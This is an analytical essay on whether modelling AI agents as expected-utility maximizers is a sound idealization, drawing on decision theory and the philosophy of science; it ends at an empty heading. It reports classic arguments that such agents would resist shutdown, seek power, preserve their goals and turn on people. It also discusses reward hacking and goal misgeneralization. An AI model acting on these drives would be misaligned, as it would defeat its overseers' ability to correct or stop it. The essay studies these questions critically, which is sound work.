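# Idealizing AI agents as expected-utility maximizers, and relaxing the idealization

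## What does it mean to model an AI system as an expected-utility maximizer?

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that gives every possible outcome a numerical score and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. Economists have used this agent as their standard model of rational choice since the middle of the twentieth century. In the late 2000s, people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began using it to model very capable AI systems. They drew several predictions from it that still shape the field: such a system would gather resources and influence, resist shutdown, and consistently pursue the wrong goal if its designers gave it one.

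Developers train a chatbot by adjusting a neural network on text and then on rewards. They don't write a utility function into it, and its choices may or may not be as consistent as the model requires. The expected-utility maximizer is therefore an idealization of these systems, a deliberate distortion that simplifies a problem or brings out what matters in it. Idealizations are common in science. A model of a pendulum that leaves out friction gets the timing of the swing roughly right, but it also implies that the pendulum will never stop. The timing prediction still roughly holds when friction is added, while the prediction of endless swinging fails because it depended on leaving friction out. Any prediction about AI drawn from the maximizer model could likewise hold for real systems or turn out to depend on the distortion.

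### Preferences, gambles and utilities

Decision theory starts from an agent's preferences. An agent prefers one option to another if it ranks the first as more desirable, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. Decision theorists call any option with uncertain results a lottery, whatever it concerns, and describe it by listing the possible outcomes with a probability for each, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The probabilities can represent objective chances or the agent's own degrees of confidence. A utility is a number that represents how desirable an outcome is to the agent relative to the others.

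A ranking shows the order of outcomes but not how strongly one is preferred to another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure this in 1926, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between them. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

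These numbers settle choices she has not yet faced. Let the "Cardiff gamble" be a 50% chance of Cardiff and a 50% chance of Amsterdam, and the "Bangkok gamble" an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of each is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(\text{Cardiff gamble}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

$$EU(\text{Bangkok gamble}) = 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.6$$

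An expected-utility maximizer takes the Bangkok gamble, even though this gives up all chance of the favourite city. The choice depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. If the traveller had been indifferent at a one-half chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 0.5 and the Bangkok gamble an expected utility of only 0.4, so she would choose the Cardiff gamble, although her ranking of the three cities would be the same. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 puts the cities at 1, 4 and 5 and the gambles at 3 and 3.4, which leaves the choice unchanged. For the same reason, we can't conclude anything from one agent's utility being 5 and another's being 3.

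### The four axioms

That calculation assumed that the traveller weighs gambles by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern removed this assumption by starting from preferences alone. They asked what conditions preferences over lotteries must meet for a utility function to describe them. Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) gives the four conditions, or axioms, in their usual modern form.

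- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them or it is indifferent, and "I can't say" is never the answer.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals. If the agent ranks three lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the one in the middle. No outcome is so terrible that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
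- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. If the traveller prefers the Bangkok gamble to the Cardiff gamble, she should still prefer it when a coin toss first decides whether she travels at all.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms are coherent, in the sense that matters for arguments about AI. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any such preferences there is a function $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome $\omega$, so that for any lotteries $L$ and $M$

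$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Here $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, and $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ yields $\omega$. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as in the holiday example. The result is a representation theorem, meaning that it links a pattern of preferences to a numerical description of them.

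The theorem does not show that any actual agent has coherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a standard for how people should decide from its use to describe or predict how they do decide, and notes that it often predicts human choices wrongly. Arguments about AI use it as a prediction, so they need a further reason to expect coherence. The usual one is that training, competition or self-improvement will remove inconsistencies that leave the agent worse off.

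Coherence does not imply that an agent has a utility function anywhere inside it. Philosophers including Lyle Zynda have pointed out that the same preferences also fit other descriptions, including one in which the agent does not maximize expected utility and its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest favouring the expected-utility description because it seems to best explain why the preferences have the structure they do. That inference is reasonable for a person who deliberates, but weaker for a neural network, because researchers have some access to the network's mechanism and need not infer it from choices alone.

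How restrictive the axioms are also depends on what counts as a preference. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, any agent that has to pick an option satisfies completeness. If a preference is a judgment that one option is better, completeness can fail, because an agent may have no judgment about how two options compare. A chatbot that has to answer "A" or "B" will always give an answer, but that answer doesn't establish that it judges that option to be better.

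Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that for any policy one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. A policy is the rule that determines an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. One such objective gives a score of 1 to every course of events in which the system behaves as it actually does, and 0 to all others. So the claim that an AI system maximizes some utility function does not by itself rule out any behaviour. Predictions about shutdown or resources require specifying what the function is about, such as games won or paperclips made, and keeping it fixed from one situation to the next.

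### How developers make a language-model agent

Levine extends the account from single choices to an agent that acts over time, using the standard formal model. The agent has a world-model, which gives the probability of each observation and of each effect of its actions, and a utility function over whole courses of events. It updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, the exact rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

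Developers build current AI agents differently. The core of such an agent is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. First, in pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. In recent years developers have added training meant to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

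In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program assigns the attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. When people use the trained model, software typically draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the model is connected to a web browser or a code interpreter, some of that text triggers actions. Because the tokens are drawn at random, two runs from the same starting point can end in different actions.

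An agent's reward is not its utility function, though many researchers called it that for years. A utility function summarizes an agent's preferences, while a reward is a number that a training program computes to change the agent, and usually nothing computes it after training. Levine notes that systems trained on a reward often do not come to pursue it, especially in conditions unlike those of training. He cites Alexander Turner's 2022 essay on the subject and experiments by Langosco and colleagues on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal.

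Many different aims can earn the same reward. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, training might produce a model that writes correct programs, one that writes whatever passes the tests, or one that copies the style of programs that usually pass. If all three score equally well in training, developers cannot tell them apart by their scores. No one yet has a theory that predicts which aim, if any, a training procedure will produce, and Levine lists such a theory among the advances AI safety most needs.

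### Where the model departs from the systems

Five of the differences between the maximizer and a language-model agent matter for the predictions about AI, but no single source describes all of the differences.

1. The maximizer has complete and stable preferences. It ranks every pair of lotteries, and the ranking does not change with the wording of a question or the time of day. Completeness is doubtful even for people: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Nothing in pretraining forces a network to have a settled answer to such questions, or to give the same answer twice.

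2. A single utility function governs everything the maximizer does, so it has one goal across contexts, however complicated that goal may be. A language model learns from text by millions of authors with conflicting aims, and developers then train it on a wide mixture of tasks. The same network debugs code for one user and consoles another. Whether one set of goals runs through all of this is something researchers have to find out by measurement.

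3. Computation is unlimited. Levine calls this a serious drawback of the classical picture, because exact belief updates are very expensive and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. As Ortega and colleagues put it, no efficient algorithm is known for finding the exact best policy when the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment, and that is the normal condition of any agent in the world.

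4. The maximizer optimizes exactly: it takes the best option however small the margin. This is a claim about the rule of choice, and it can come apart from the claim about computation. An agent with few resources may pick the very best of the three options it has considered, and an agent with vast resources may stop at the first option that is good enough. Ortega and colleagues also observe that a perfect maximizer can never gain by randomizing, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well. Language models randomize all the time.

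5. Beliefs and goals sit in separate compartments. In the formal model one can replace the utility function and leave the world-model untouched, much as the same delivery drone, in Levine's example, can carry a pizza or a bomb. A neural network has one set of parameters, and training shapes whatever serves as belief and whatever serves as goal together. There are rival formal models without the clean split, including one that treats the agent as a predictor and writes its goal as a probability distribution over what it will observe.

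### The conclusions at stake

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, are the classic statements of these predictions. Both reasoned from a model, years before there were language-model agents to observe. Omohundro relied explicitly on expected utility. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the conference presentation of his paper, he invoked the representation theorem and argued that a self-improving system would work to eliminate its own irrationalities until it behaved like a rational economic agent. Bostrom assumed less. His main thesis does not mention the expected-utility axioms and needs an agent with a final goal and enough intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

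Shutdown avoidance is the simplest of the predictions. Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it assigns very low utility to any action that lets someone turn it off, and it will act to prevent this even if no one programmed it to want to survive. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to the claim that an agent should try to stay on if it can only reach its goal while running. This version doesn't mention utilities or probabilities, which suggests that the argument may not need much of the idealized model. It still assumes that the agent cares about future chess games and considers them when deciding whether to let someone turn it off.

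Bostrom likewise limited the point to agents whose final goals extend into the future. He added that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as some copy keeps the goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives (2013)* argues instead that copies will usually still protect themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

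Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals. Omohundro argued that AI systems will try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy because these help with almost any goal, and that the systems will have no built-in concern for who gets hurt. Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples include self-preservation, better technology and resources. Later researchers proved formal versions for agents that follow optimal policies.

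How many resources an agent would seek depends heavily on the model. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, an expected-utility maximizer can keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent that only had to be sure enough would stop once it was. Bostrom makes exceptions to the prediction that agents seek more resources for those without easy ways to acquire them and for latecomers whose rivals have already taken everything.

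The remaining prediction is the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. It rests partly on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a highly capable agent need not have good aims. It also rests on the claim that the agent will protect whatever goal it has. Omohundro argued that an agent with a changed utility function would maximize something else, so the best way to maximize its present function is to keep it. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for retaliation to deter attackers.

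Together, the two halves imply that a mistake in the goal does not correct itself with time or greater intelligence. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turn on them when it expects more digits from destroying them. Of the three predictions, this one depends most on the first two idealizations, since an agent must have one stable goal before it can guard or hide that goal. A system whose aims shifted from one conversation to the next could still do great damage, but its failures would not necessarily all push toward the same outcome.

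## What is Galilean idealization, and how does de-idealization test a model?

A model that deliberately distorts its subject will be right about some things and wrong about others. Philosophers of science have worked for about forty years on how to tell which, and most start from Ernan McMullin's paper *Galilean Idealization* (1985). The name refers to Galileo, who reasoned about pendulums with weightless wires and no air resistance, although he knew from long experiment that the swings of real pendulums shrink over time.

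A Galilean idealization is a distortion that scientists introduce to keep a problem solvable and intend to remove step by step later. To de-idealize a model, they replace the distortion with something more realistic, or check the model against something more realistic, to see whether its conclusions hold. McMullin appealed to this process in arguing against Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher who held that the explanatory laws of physics ignore causes that are at work and so do not truly describe the world. He accepted that physicists rely on false assumptions, but replied that they can often remove one and see what happens to the results.

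### Simplifying the mathematics, the object and the situation

McMullin held that idealization begins as soon as a scientist describes a physical situation in mathematics, hoping that the essentials will fit. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022), a seminar handout that quotes McMullin's paper at length, reports his defence of this mathematical idealization. Science has a long record of finding mathematics for whatever it studies, and McMullin credited this less to the simplicity of nature than to the "almost unlimited plasticity" of mathematics. Bakshi objects that this begs the question against anyone who doubts that nature is mathematical. The objection is stronger outside physics. A utility function is also a mathematical idealization, and it fits only agents whose preferences are coherent.

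Construct idealization simplifies the scientist's model of an object. The ideal gas is the standard example. Its molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another, and on those assumptions the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a gas obey

$$PV = nRT,$$

where $n$ measures the amount of gas and $R$ is a constant. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. The physicist Johannes van der Waals put the missing features back by adding two constants, $a$ for the strength of the forces between molecules and $b$ for the room they take up:

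$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero returns the ideal law. Luo and Chua (2026) point out in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the fuller equation also shows where the ideal law is safe to use, because the corrections shrink at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure or low temperature the corrections matter a great deal, and the van der Waals equation gives at least a rough account of how a vapour turns into a liquid, which the ideal law can't do.

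McMullin called the ideal gas a formal idealization, which scientists correct by making the model more specific. A material idealization leaves part of the object unspecified for the time being. His example was Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom as a small, dense nucleus with electrons around it. Later physicists had to find out what the nucleus contained.

Causal idealization simplifies the situation itself. McMullin credited Galileo with the insight that people can understand a complex set of causes only by taking each one separately and then combining them. An experimenter can separate causes with apparatus, and a theorist can do it in thought. To see what gravity alone does to a feather, one removes the air. A philosophy lecture, *Idealisation*, describes this test in a NASA chamber, where about two grams of air remained after pumping, enough to ruffle the feather a little. Apollo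 15's crew ran the test in a better vacuum on the Moon in 1971, where the same volume would contain about a hundredth of a microgram of gas.

### Why adding details back counts as evidence

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom was McMullin's main example of a model that improved as physicists removed its distortions. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and therefore motionless. He treated the electron as a particle on a fixed orbit that gives off no radiation, although the physics of his day implied that it should. He also ignored relativity, even though the electron moves at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. These assumptions and a few known constants are enough to calculate the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The result matched the measured value to three figures.

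In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's model to relativistic orbits. His version gave more accurate energy levels and accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which lines that look single are several lines close together. For an electron much slower than light, it gives the same results as Bohr's.

McMullin asked why such corrections should work. If Bohr's atom had been just a device for producing the right number, there would have been no reason to expect that making it more like a real atom in one respect would improve its predictions, let alone help it account for another phenomenon. He concluded that the model must have had the structure of the atom roughly right. He thought this kind of fertility gave perhaps the strongest grounds for scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world at least approximately as it is.

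The argument works only if scientists have independent grounds for the corrections. According to Wayne's *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, McMullin requires that physicists be able to bring the model into closer and closer agreement with observation by steps that theory justifies, without ad hoc patches. Sommerfeld's correction meets this condition because physicists already had relativity and knew that it applied to fast electrons.

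Even so, the argument proves less than McMullin hoped. Bakshi calls one version of it an easy way out, and Bohr's atom is an awkward example for it. Corrections eventually stopped closing the gap between Bohr's model and experiment, and physicists replaced the model with quantum mechanics, in which electrons have no definite orbits. The earlier, successful corrections supported the model's account of hydrogen's energy levels, which physicists still use as a first approximation, but they did not show that the orbits were real. So successful corrections support only the features of a model that survive them, and defending any other feature requires separate evidence.

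### A falling body with and without air

The simplest worked example comes from Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, and Bakshi gives the steps. A mass of one kilogram falls from rest through air that resists it in proportion to its speed $v$. Gravity adds speed at a constant rate $g$, and drag takes some away, more of it the faster the mass falls:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - \mu v.$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the air resists. The solution is

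$$v(t) = \frac{g}{\mu}\left(1 - e^{-\mu t}\right).$$

In the ideal case there is no air, $\mu$ is zero, and the speed is just $v = gt$. To see how the two are related, one can write the solution as a series:

$$v(t) = gt - \frac{g\mu t^2}{2} + \frac{g\mu^2 t^3}{6} - \dots$$

The first term is the ideal law and the rest are corrections. Dividing the second term by the first gives $\mu t/2$, which is roughly the fraction by which the ideal law overshoots when $\mu t$ is small. The error therefore depends on the drag multiplied by the duration of the fall, so even light drag can produce a large error if the fall lasts long enough. With $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared, the speeds in metres per second are as follows.

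| Drag $\mu$ | Time $t$ (seconds) | $\mu t$ | Speed with drag | Ideal speed $gt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 619 | 980 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 12.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 19.5 | 98 |

In the top row, the ideal law is off by 1%, an error few people would mind. The second row has the same light drag, but the fall lasts fifty times as long, and the ideal law overestimates the speed by more than half. In the bottom row, it gives five times the true speed.

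The ideal law also implies that the speed grows forever. With any drag at all, the mass approaches a top speed of $g/\mu$, which is 19.6 metres per second when $\mu$ is 0.5 and 980 when it is 0.01. So leaving out the air is harmless for a question about the first two seconds, but it gives the wrong kind of answer about the long run. Something similar could happen with agents. An agent that comes very close to maximizing expected utility in each choice might still end up far from the maximizer's path after thousands of choices, if its small departures add up instead of cancelling out.

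### Does the behaviour approach the ideal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes the philosopher Ronald Laymon's general condition for trusting an ideal limit, the perfect case that real cases may or may not approach smoothly. The closer a system's properties come to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to ideal behaviour. If that holds, scientists can study the perfect case and apply the conclusions to imperfect ones.

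The falling mass's speed after two seconds meets Laymon's condition. It is 12.4 metres per second when $\mu$ is 0.5, 17.8 when it is 0.1 and 19.4 when it is 0.01, approaching the ideal 19.6. Feathers also meet the condition as one goes from an ordinary room to the pumped-out chamber to the Moon. Both examples are convincing because they include intermediate cases. A proof that a perfect maximizer would resist shutdown covers only the limit, so Laymon's condition would also require results about agents that fall a little short of perfect, and then a little further short.

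Sometimes the behaviour doesn't approach the ideal as the idealization is relaxed less and less, and physicists call this a singular limit. A pendulum without friction would swing forever, but any friction, however slight, makes the swing shrink towards zero in the long run. Reducing the friction only delays this, so the long-run behaviour changes abruptly at zero friction.

Wayne argues that Galileo's pendulum also fails McMullin's own standard. Galileo assumed that air resistance grows in proportion to speed, which gives an equation that physicists can solve exactly. For real pendulums like his, the resistance also includes a part that grows with the square of the speed, and the resulting equation has no exact solution. The usual method, which starts from the frictionless case and adds small corrections, fails over long times because some of the corrections grow without bound.

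Physicists have other methods that can be made as accurate as they like, but the one Wayne describes must assume from the start that the swing changes slowly. He says physicists know this from watching pendulums and can't derive it from the equation. He concludes that theory alone can't justify the correction, and that one of McMullin's model cases therefore isn't a Galilean idealization.

This seems to me a stronger point against McMullin's standard than against using frictionless pendulums. Wayne agrees that the simple model works well over short times. The long-run failure has little to do with drag depending on the square of the speed, since a pendulum with the simpler kind of drag also comes to rest.

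Luo and Chua quote the philosopher of physics John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed." By this principle, the pendulum's endless swinging is an artifact of the model, but the roughly regular timing of its small swings is genuine.

Applying the principle takes some care, because an influence can remain when its usual result does not. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, uses the behaviour of gases to make the distinction. At a constant temperature, Boyle's law holds that pressure times volume stays the same, so doubling the volume halves the pressure. Drop the assumption of constant temperature and the more general law is

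$$\frac{P_1V_1}{T_1} = \frac{P_2V_2}{T_2}.$$

If a gas's volume doubles while its absolute temperature triples, its pressure rises by half. Boyle's prediction fails, but the larger volume still lowers the pressure, which would otherwise have tripled. Weirich holds that a well-built idealization controls other factors without changing the effect of the factors under study.

By the same reasoning, an AI system that lets people switch it off might still have some tendency to avoid shutdown that its training outweighs. But a tendency that is always outweighed looks the same from outside as no tendency, so anyone who claims the system has one should say under what conditions it would show.

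Weirich studies the theory of rational choice, so his work bears closely on the question about maximizers. He starts with an agent that knows exactly what would follow from each option and picks the one with the highest utility. He then lets the agent be uncertain, and the same rule holds with expected utility in place of utility. Next he limits how many considerations the agent can weigh without effort. The agent now evaluates only the consequences that its choice can affect, and Weirich argues that the ranking of options stays the same because all other consequences are common to every option.

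Weirich removes these idealizations one at a time, as McMullin wanted, but his models concern what a rational agent ought to choose. Philosophers can settle that by argument, whereas a prediction about an AI system also requires that the system actually choose that way. Weirich also still assumes that finding the relevant considerations takes the agent no time or effort.

### Approximations and stand-in systems

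Someone who uses $v = gt$ for a mass falling through air could be describing the real mass a little inaccurately, having dropped the small terms from the series for its speed. Or they could be describing exactly a different mass, one that falls through a vacuum and stands in for the real one. Norton calls the inexact description an approximation and reserves the word idealization for the stand-in system, which may be real or fictitious. His sense is narrower than the ordinary one, in which any deliberate distortion counts.

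The distinction matters because a stand-in system has properties of its own, and some may be strange. *Idealisation* illustrates this with two shapes. The first is a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, with a radius of one unit. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. The ratio is about 2.12 when the straight part is 10 units long and 2.001 when it is 1,000 units long. An infinitely long capsule also has a ratio of 2, so it stands in well for a very long one.

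As a sphere grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, which is 3 divided by the radius, approaches zero. But an infinite sphere would fill all of space and have no surface, so it has no such ratio. We can say that a large sphere's ratio is close to zero, though it is a mistake to reason about large spheres from the properties of an infinite one.

In physics, the dispute is about models of boiling and similar changes, which often assume infinitely many molecules. The encyclopedia reports that Robert Batterman takes the singular limits in these models as a sign that new phenomena emerge at large scales, while Jeremy Butterfield thinks they are compatible with explaining the whole by its parts. Norton argues that infinite systems can have unexpected and even inconsistent properties, so physicists should treat these idealizations as mere approximations, meaning inexact descriptions of large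 but finite systems.

The perfect expected-utility maximizer is a stand-in system in Norton's sense. Theorems about it are true of that system, but applying them to a trained network takes a further argument. The statement that a particular chatbot usually picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights is an approximation. It describes the chatbot itself and allows for exceptions, but much less follows from it. People arguing about AI risk can slide from the approximation to the idealization by first noting that a system is roughly consistent and then reasoning about what a perfectly consistent agent would do.

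### Why removing an idealization is rarely a simple reversal

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that it is overly simple and often misguided to picture scientists stripping details from a full description and later putting them back, as McMullin's account can suggest. Scientists rarely begin with a full description, and the parts of a finished model depend on one another, so it can be hard to change one without disturbing the rest.

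Their examples come from economics, but the complaint applies at least as well to the utility maximizer in arguments about AI. That model is much older than language models, so nobody arrived at it by simplifying one, and there is no list of deleted details to restore.

Knuuttila and Morgan group the work that scientists actually do under four headings.

Recomposing a model means changing its parts to match more of the causes at work. A model leaves out some causes, ignores others as too small to matter and holds others constant. Scientists may not know all the missing causes, and the effects of small ones can add up. When causes interact, adding one back changes how the existing parts behave, so an economist who does this ends up rebuilding the model.

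Reformulating means changing the mathematical form. A well-known economic model of saving has only two generations, workers and retirees, because two are easy to handle. Adding children would make it more realistic but harder to solve. Some assumptions are there only to make the mathematics work, and it is unclear what a realistic version of them would be. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova asks, for instance, whether it is more realistic for people's valuations to vary continuously or in steps, when it is already doubtful that people form beliefs by drawing a value from a probability distribution. Completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options, raises the same problem in the maximizer model. Without it, no single utility function represents the agent's preferences, so the theorist needs a different mathematical object, such as a set of utility functions.

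Concretizing means giving an abstract concept specific content. Knuuttila and Morgan's main example is utility, which health economists have turned into quality-adjusted life years so that they can compare treatments. This measure counts extra years of life, weighted by how good those years are for the patient. It is more concrete than utility but still depends on that concept, which can be made concrete in quite different ways elsewhere.

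In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave his ideal "economic man" perfect knowledge and perfect foresight to see what fully rational behaviour would look like. Taking away the perfect knowledge is harder than it sounds, because ignorance, as Knight saw it, comes in two kinds: risk, where one can write down probabilities, and genuine uncertainty, where one can't. He later described his ideal man as a slot machine with no intelligence or power to reason. On that view, a realistic version also needs the ability to reason, which is much harder to add than ignorance.

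Situating means fitting the model to a particular setting. The supply-and-demand diagram needed different versions for racehorses, of which few are for sale at any time, and for fish, which spoil. Economists had to reinterpret the diagram for the labour market, which led to the idea of "voluntary unemployment", that people without work have chosen leisure. Knuuttila and Morgan see no reason to expect a single de-idealization that works everywhere. A programme against poverty that succeeds in one place often fails in another. This suggests that a maximizer model adjusted for a coding assistant could need adjusting again for a system that trades shares or one that holds long conversations.

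### Comparing a model with something more realistic

Luo and Chua don't think that de-idealization, as McMullin described it, has to aim at a complete description of the real system. McMullin wrote of adding complexities back gradually, and Sommerfeld's improved model of the atom still had a proton with no internal structure. The philosopher Michael Weisberg reads the Galilean approach as having complete description as its ultimate goal. Luo and Chua agree that this goal is out of reach, since even the best physical theories break down somewhere, so no model would pass a test that required reaching it.

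Luo and Chua ask for less, arguing that a model earns some justification when scientists show that it is close to a more realistic one in the respects that matter for their purpose. The more realistic model can also contain distortions, as long as there are prior theoretical reasons to think it nearer the truth. How close the two must be also depends on the purpose. A stick figure is a good enough model of a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. Scientists may keep using the simple model after checking it because it is easier to use or explains better.

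They distinguish intra-model, inter-model and measurement de-idealization, according to what the scientist compares the model with.

Intra-model de-idealization compares models in the same family, which differ only in the value of some quantity, such as the drag $\mu$ for the falling mass or $a$ and $b$ for gases. The scientist sets the quantity to a realistic value, moves it towards the ideal one and checks whether the results converge. When this works, it is the strongest test, because it gives the size of the error and the conditions under which the error is small.

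The method has limits. Some assumptions are too interdependent to vary one at a time. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) raises this objection to the whole idea of dividing a model into accurate and inaccurate parts. In other cases, the results jump when the quantity reaches its ideal value. Scientists also often find the right family of models only long after they start relying on the original one.

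For the maximizer, the quantity might be how reliably an agent picks the better of two options, ranging from random choice to perfect maximization. A theorist could then check whether the conclusion that the agent seeks power, for example, weakens gradually as reliability falls, holds over most of the range, or fails as soon as the agent is less than perfect.

Inter-model de-idealization compares models that don't belong to one family. Luo and Chua's main example is the black hole. Physicists first found black holes as exact solutions of Einstein's equations, and they could find these solutions only by assuming perfect symmetry, such as a spherical shape. The solutions contained singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Since no real star is perfectly symmetrical, many suspected that the singularities came from assuming symmetry.

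Starting in 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur under some general conditions, even without assuming symmetry. One of those conditions was the existence of "trapped surfaces", which signal that gravity is focusing light inwards. For a long time nobody could show that these would form, until Demetrios Christodoulou showed in 2009 that they can develop from generic starting conditions.

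The theorems define a singularity differently from the exact solutions, as a path through space and time that ends and can't be extended. Luo and Chua say that the two concepts are continuous because both mark the place where the classical description fails, though neither always implies the other. Whether two concepts are close enough to count as the same effect is a matter of judgment, and AI researchers face the same judgment with "power". One model may define power as the number of states an agent can reach, and another as how well an agent can be expected to achieve randomly chosen goals, so a result about the first may not hold for the second.

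This kind of comparison is close to robustness analysis, which checks whether a conclusion follows from several models with different simplifying assumptions. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between different subjects. For example, physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only in an imaginary universe that becomes exactly flat infinitely far away. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli argue that the waves really carry energy by comparing them with electromagnetic waves, such as radio, which certainly do.

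Gomes and Rovelli show that the relevant quantity barely changes when measured at a large finite distance, for both gravitational and radio waves. They also show that a passing gravitational wave would heat a rod by making beads slide along it, much as a radio wave delivers energy to an antenna. A shared equation alone would not have justified the comparison. Someone who argues from the behaviour of companies or evolved animals to the behaviour of AI systems also needs to explain why the two are alike in the way that matters.

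In measurement de-idealization, scientists repeatedly compare a model's predictions with measurements as they refine both. A single match is weak evidence for the model, so the important test is whether the residual, the part of the data that the model leaves unexplained, shrinks as the model improves.

The Moon's orbit is an oval that slowly turns, and a first calculation from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate of turning. Some astronomers began to doubt the law. Then Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation a step further and accounted for the missing half. The size of the residual, the gap between prediction and observation, shows how far to trust the simple version of a model. If the residual grows after a refinement, that counts against the refinement, and if no refinement removes it, as happened with Bohr's atom, that counts against the model.

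Luo and Chua's other example is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Most physicists thought it irrelevant to real magnets when it appeared in the 1920s, but it gained respect in the 1960s as a model of gases near the critical point, where liquid and vapour stop being distinct. Experiments put $\delta$, a number that describes this region, at about 4.2, while the older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2. Luo and Chua count this in the model's favour, but its error was only slightly smaller, 1.0 against 1.2. The better evidence is that the gap between the model and experiment narrowed as physicists refined both.

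McMullin would have resisted calling any of this de-idealization. He had little regard for "saving the appearances", and he thought a model suspect when scientists correct it by techniques that have no theoretical justification, however well it then predicts. He was criticizing quantum field theory, in which physicists removed infinite results by a procedure they couldn't justify. Luo and Chua answer that the resulting predictions were extremely accurate across a very wide range of experiments, and that this supported the theory well before physicists justified the procedure in the 1970s. They concede that someone who wants to use "de-idealization" more strictly may call measurement a separate way of justifying a model.

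McMullin's worry is more serious for the utility maximizer than for quantum field theory. Any policy is optimal for some objective, so a researcher who may change the utility function after every surprising result can always bring the residual to zero without learning anything about the system. Measurement can test the maximizer only if the researcher fixes the utility function beforehand. This matters because the other comparisons are harder to make for AI than for gases or atoms. Luo and Chua require prior reasons for thinking one model more realistic than another. The theory of matter supplied those reasons for gases, but nothing comparable exists yet for the aims of trained networks, so much of the evidence has to come from measuring the systems themselves.

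## What kind of idealization is the utility maximizer?

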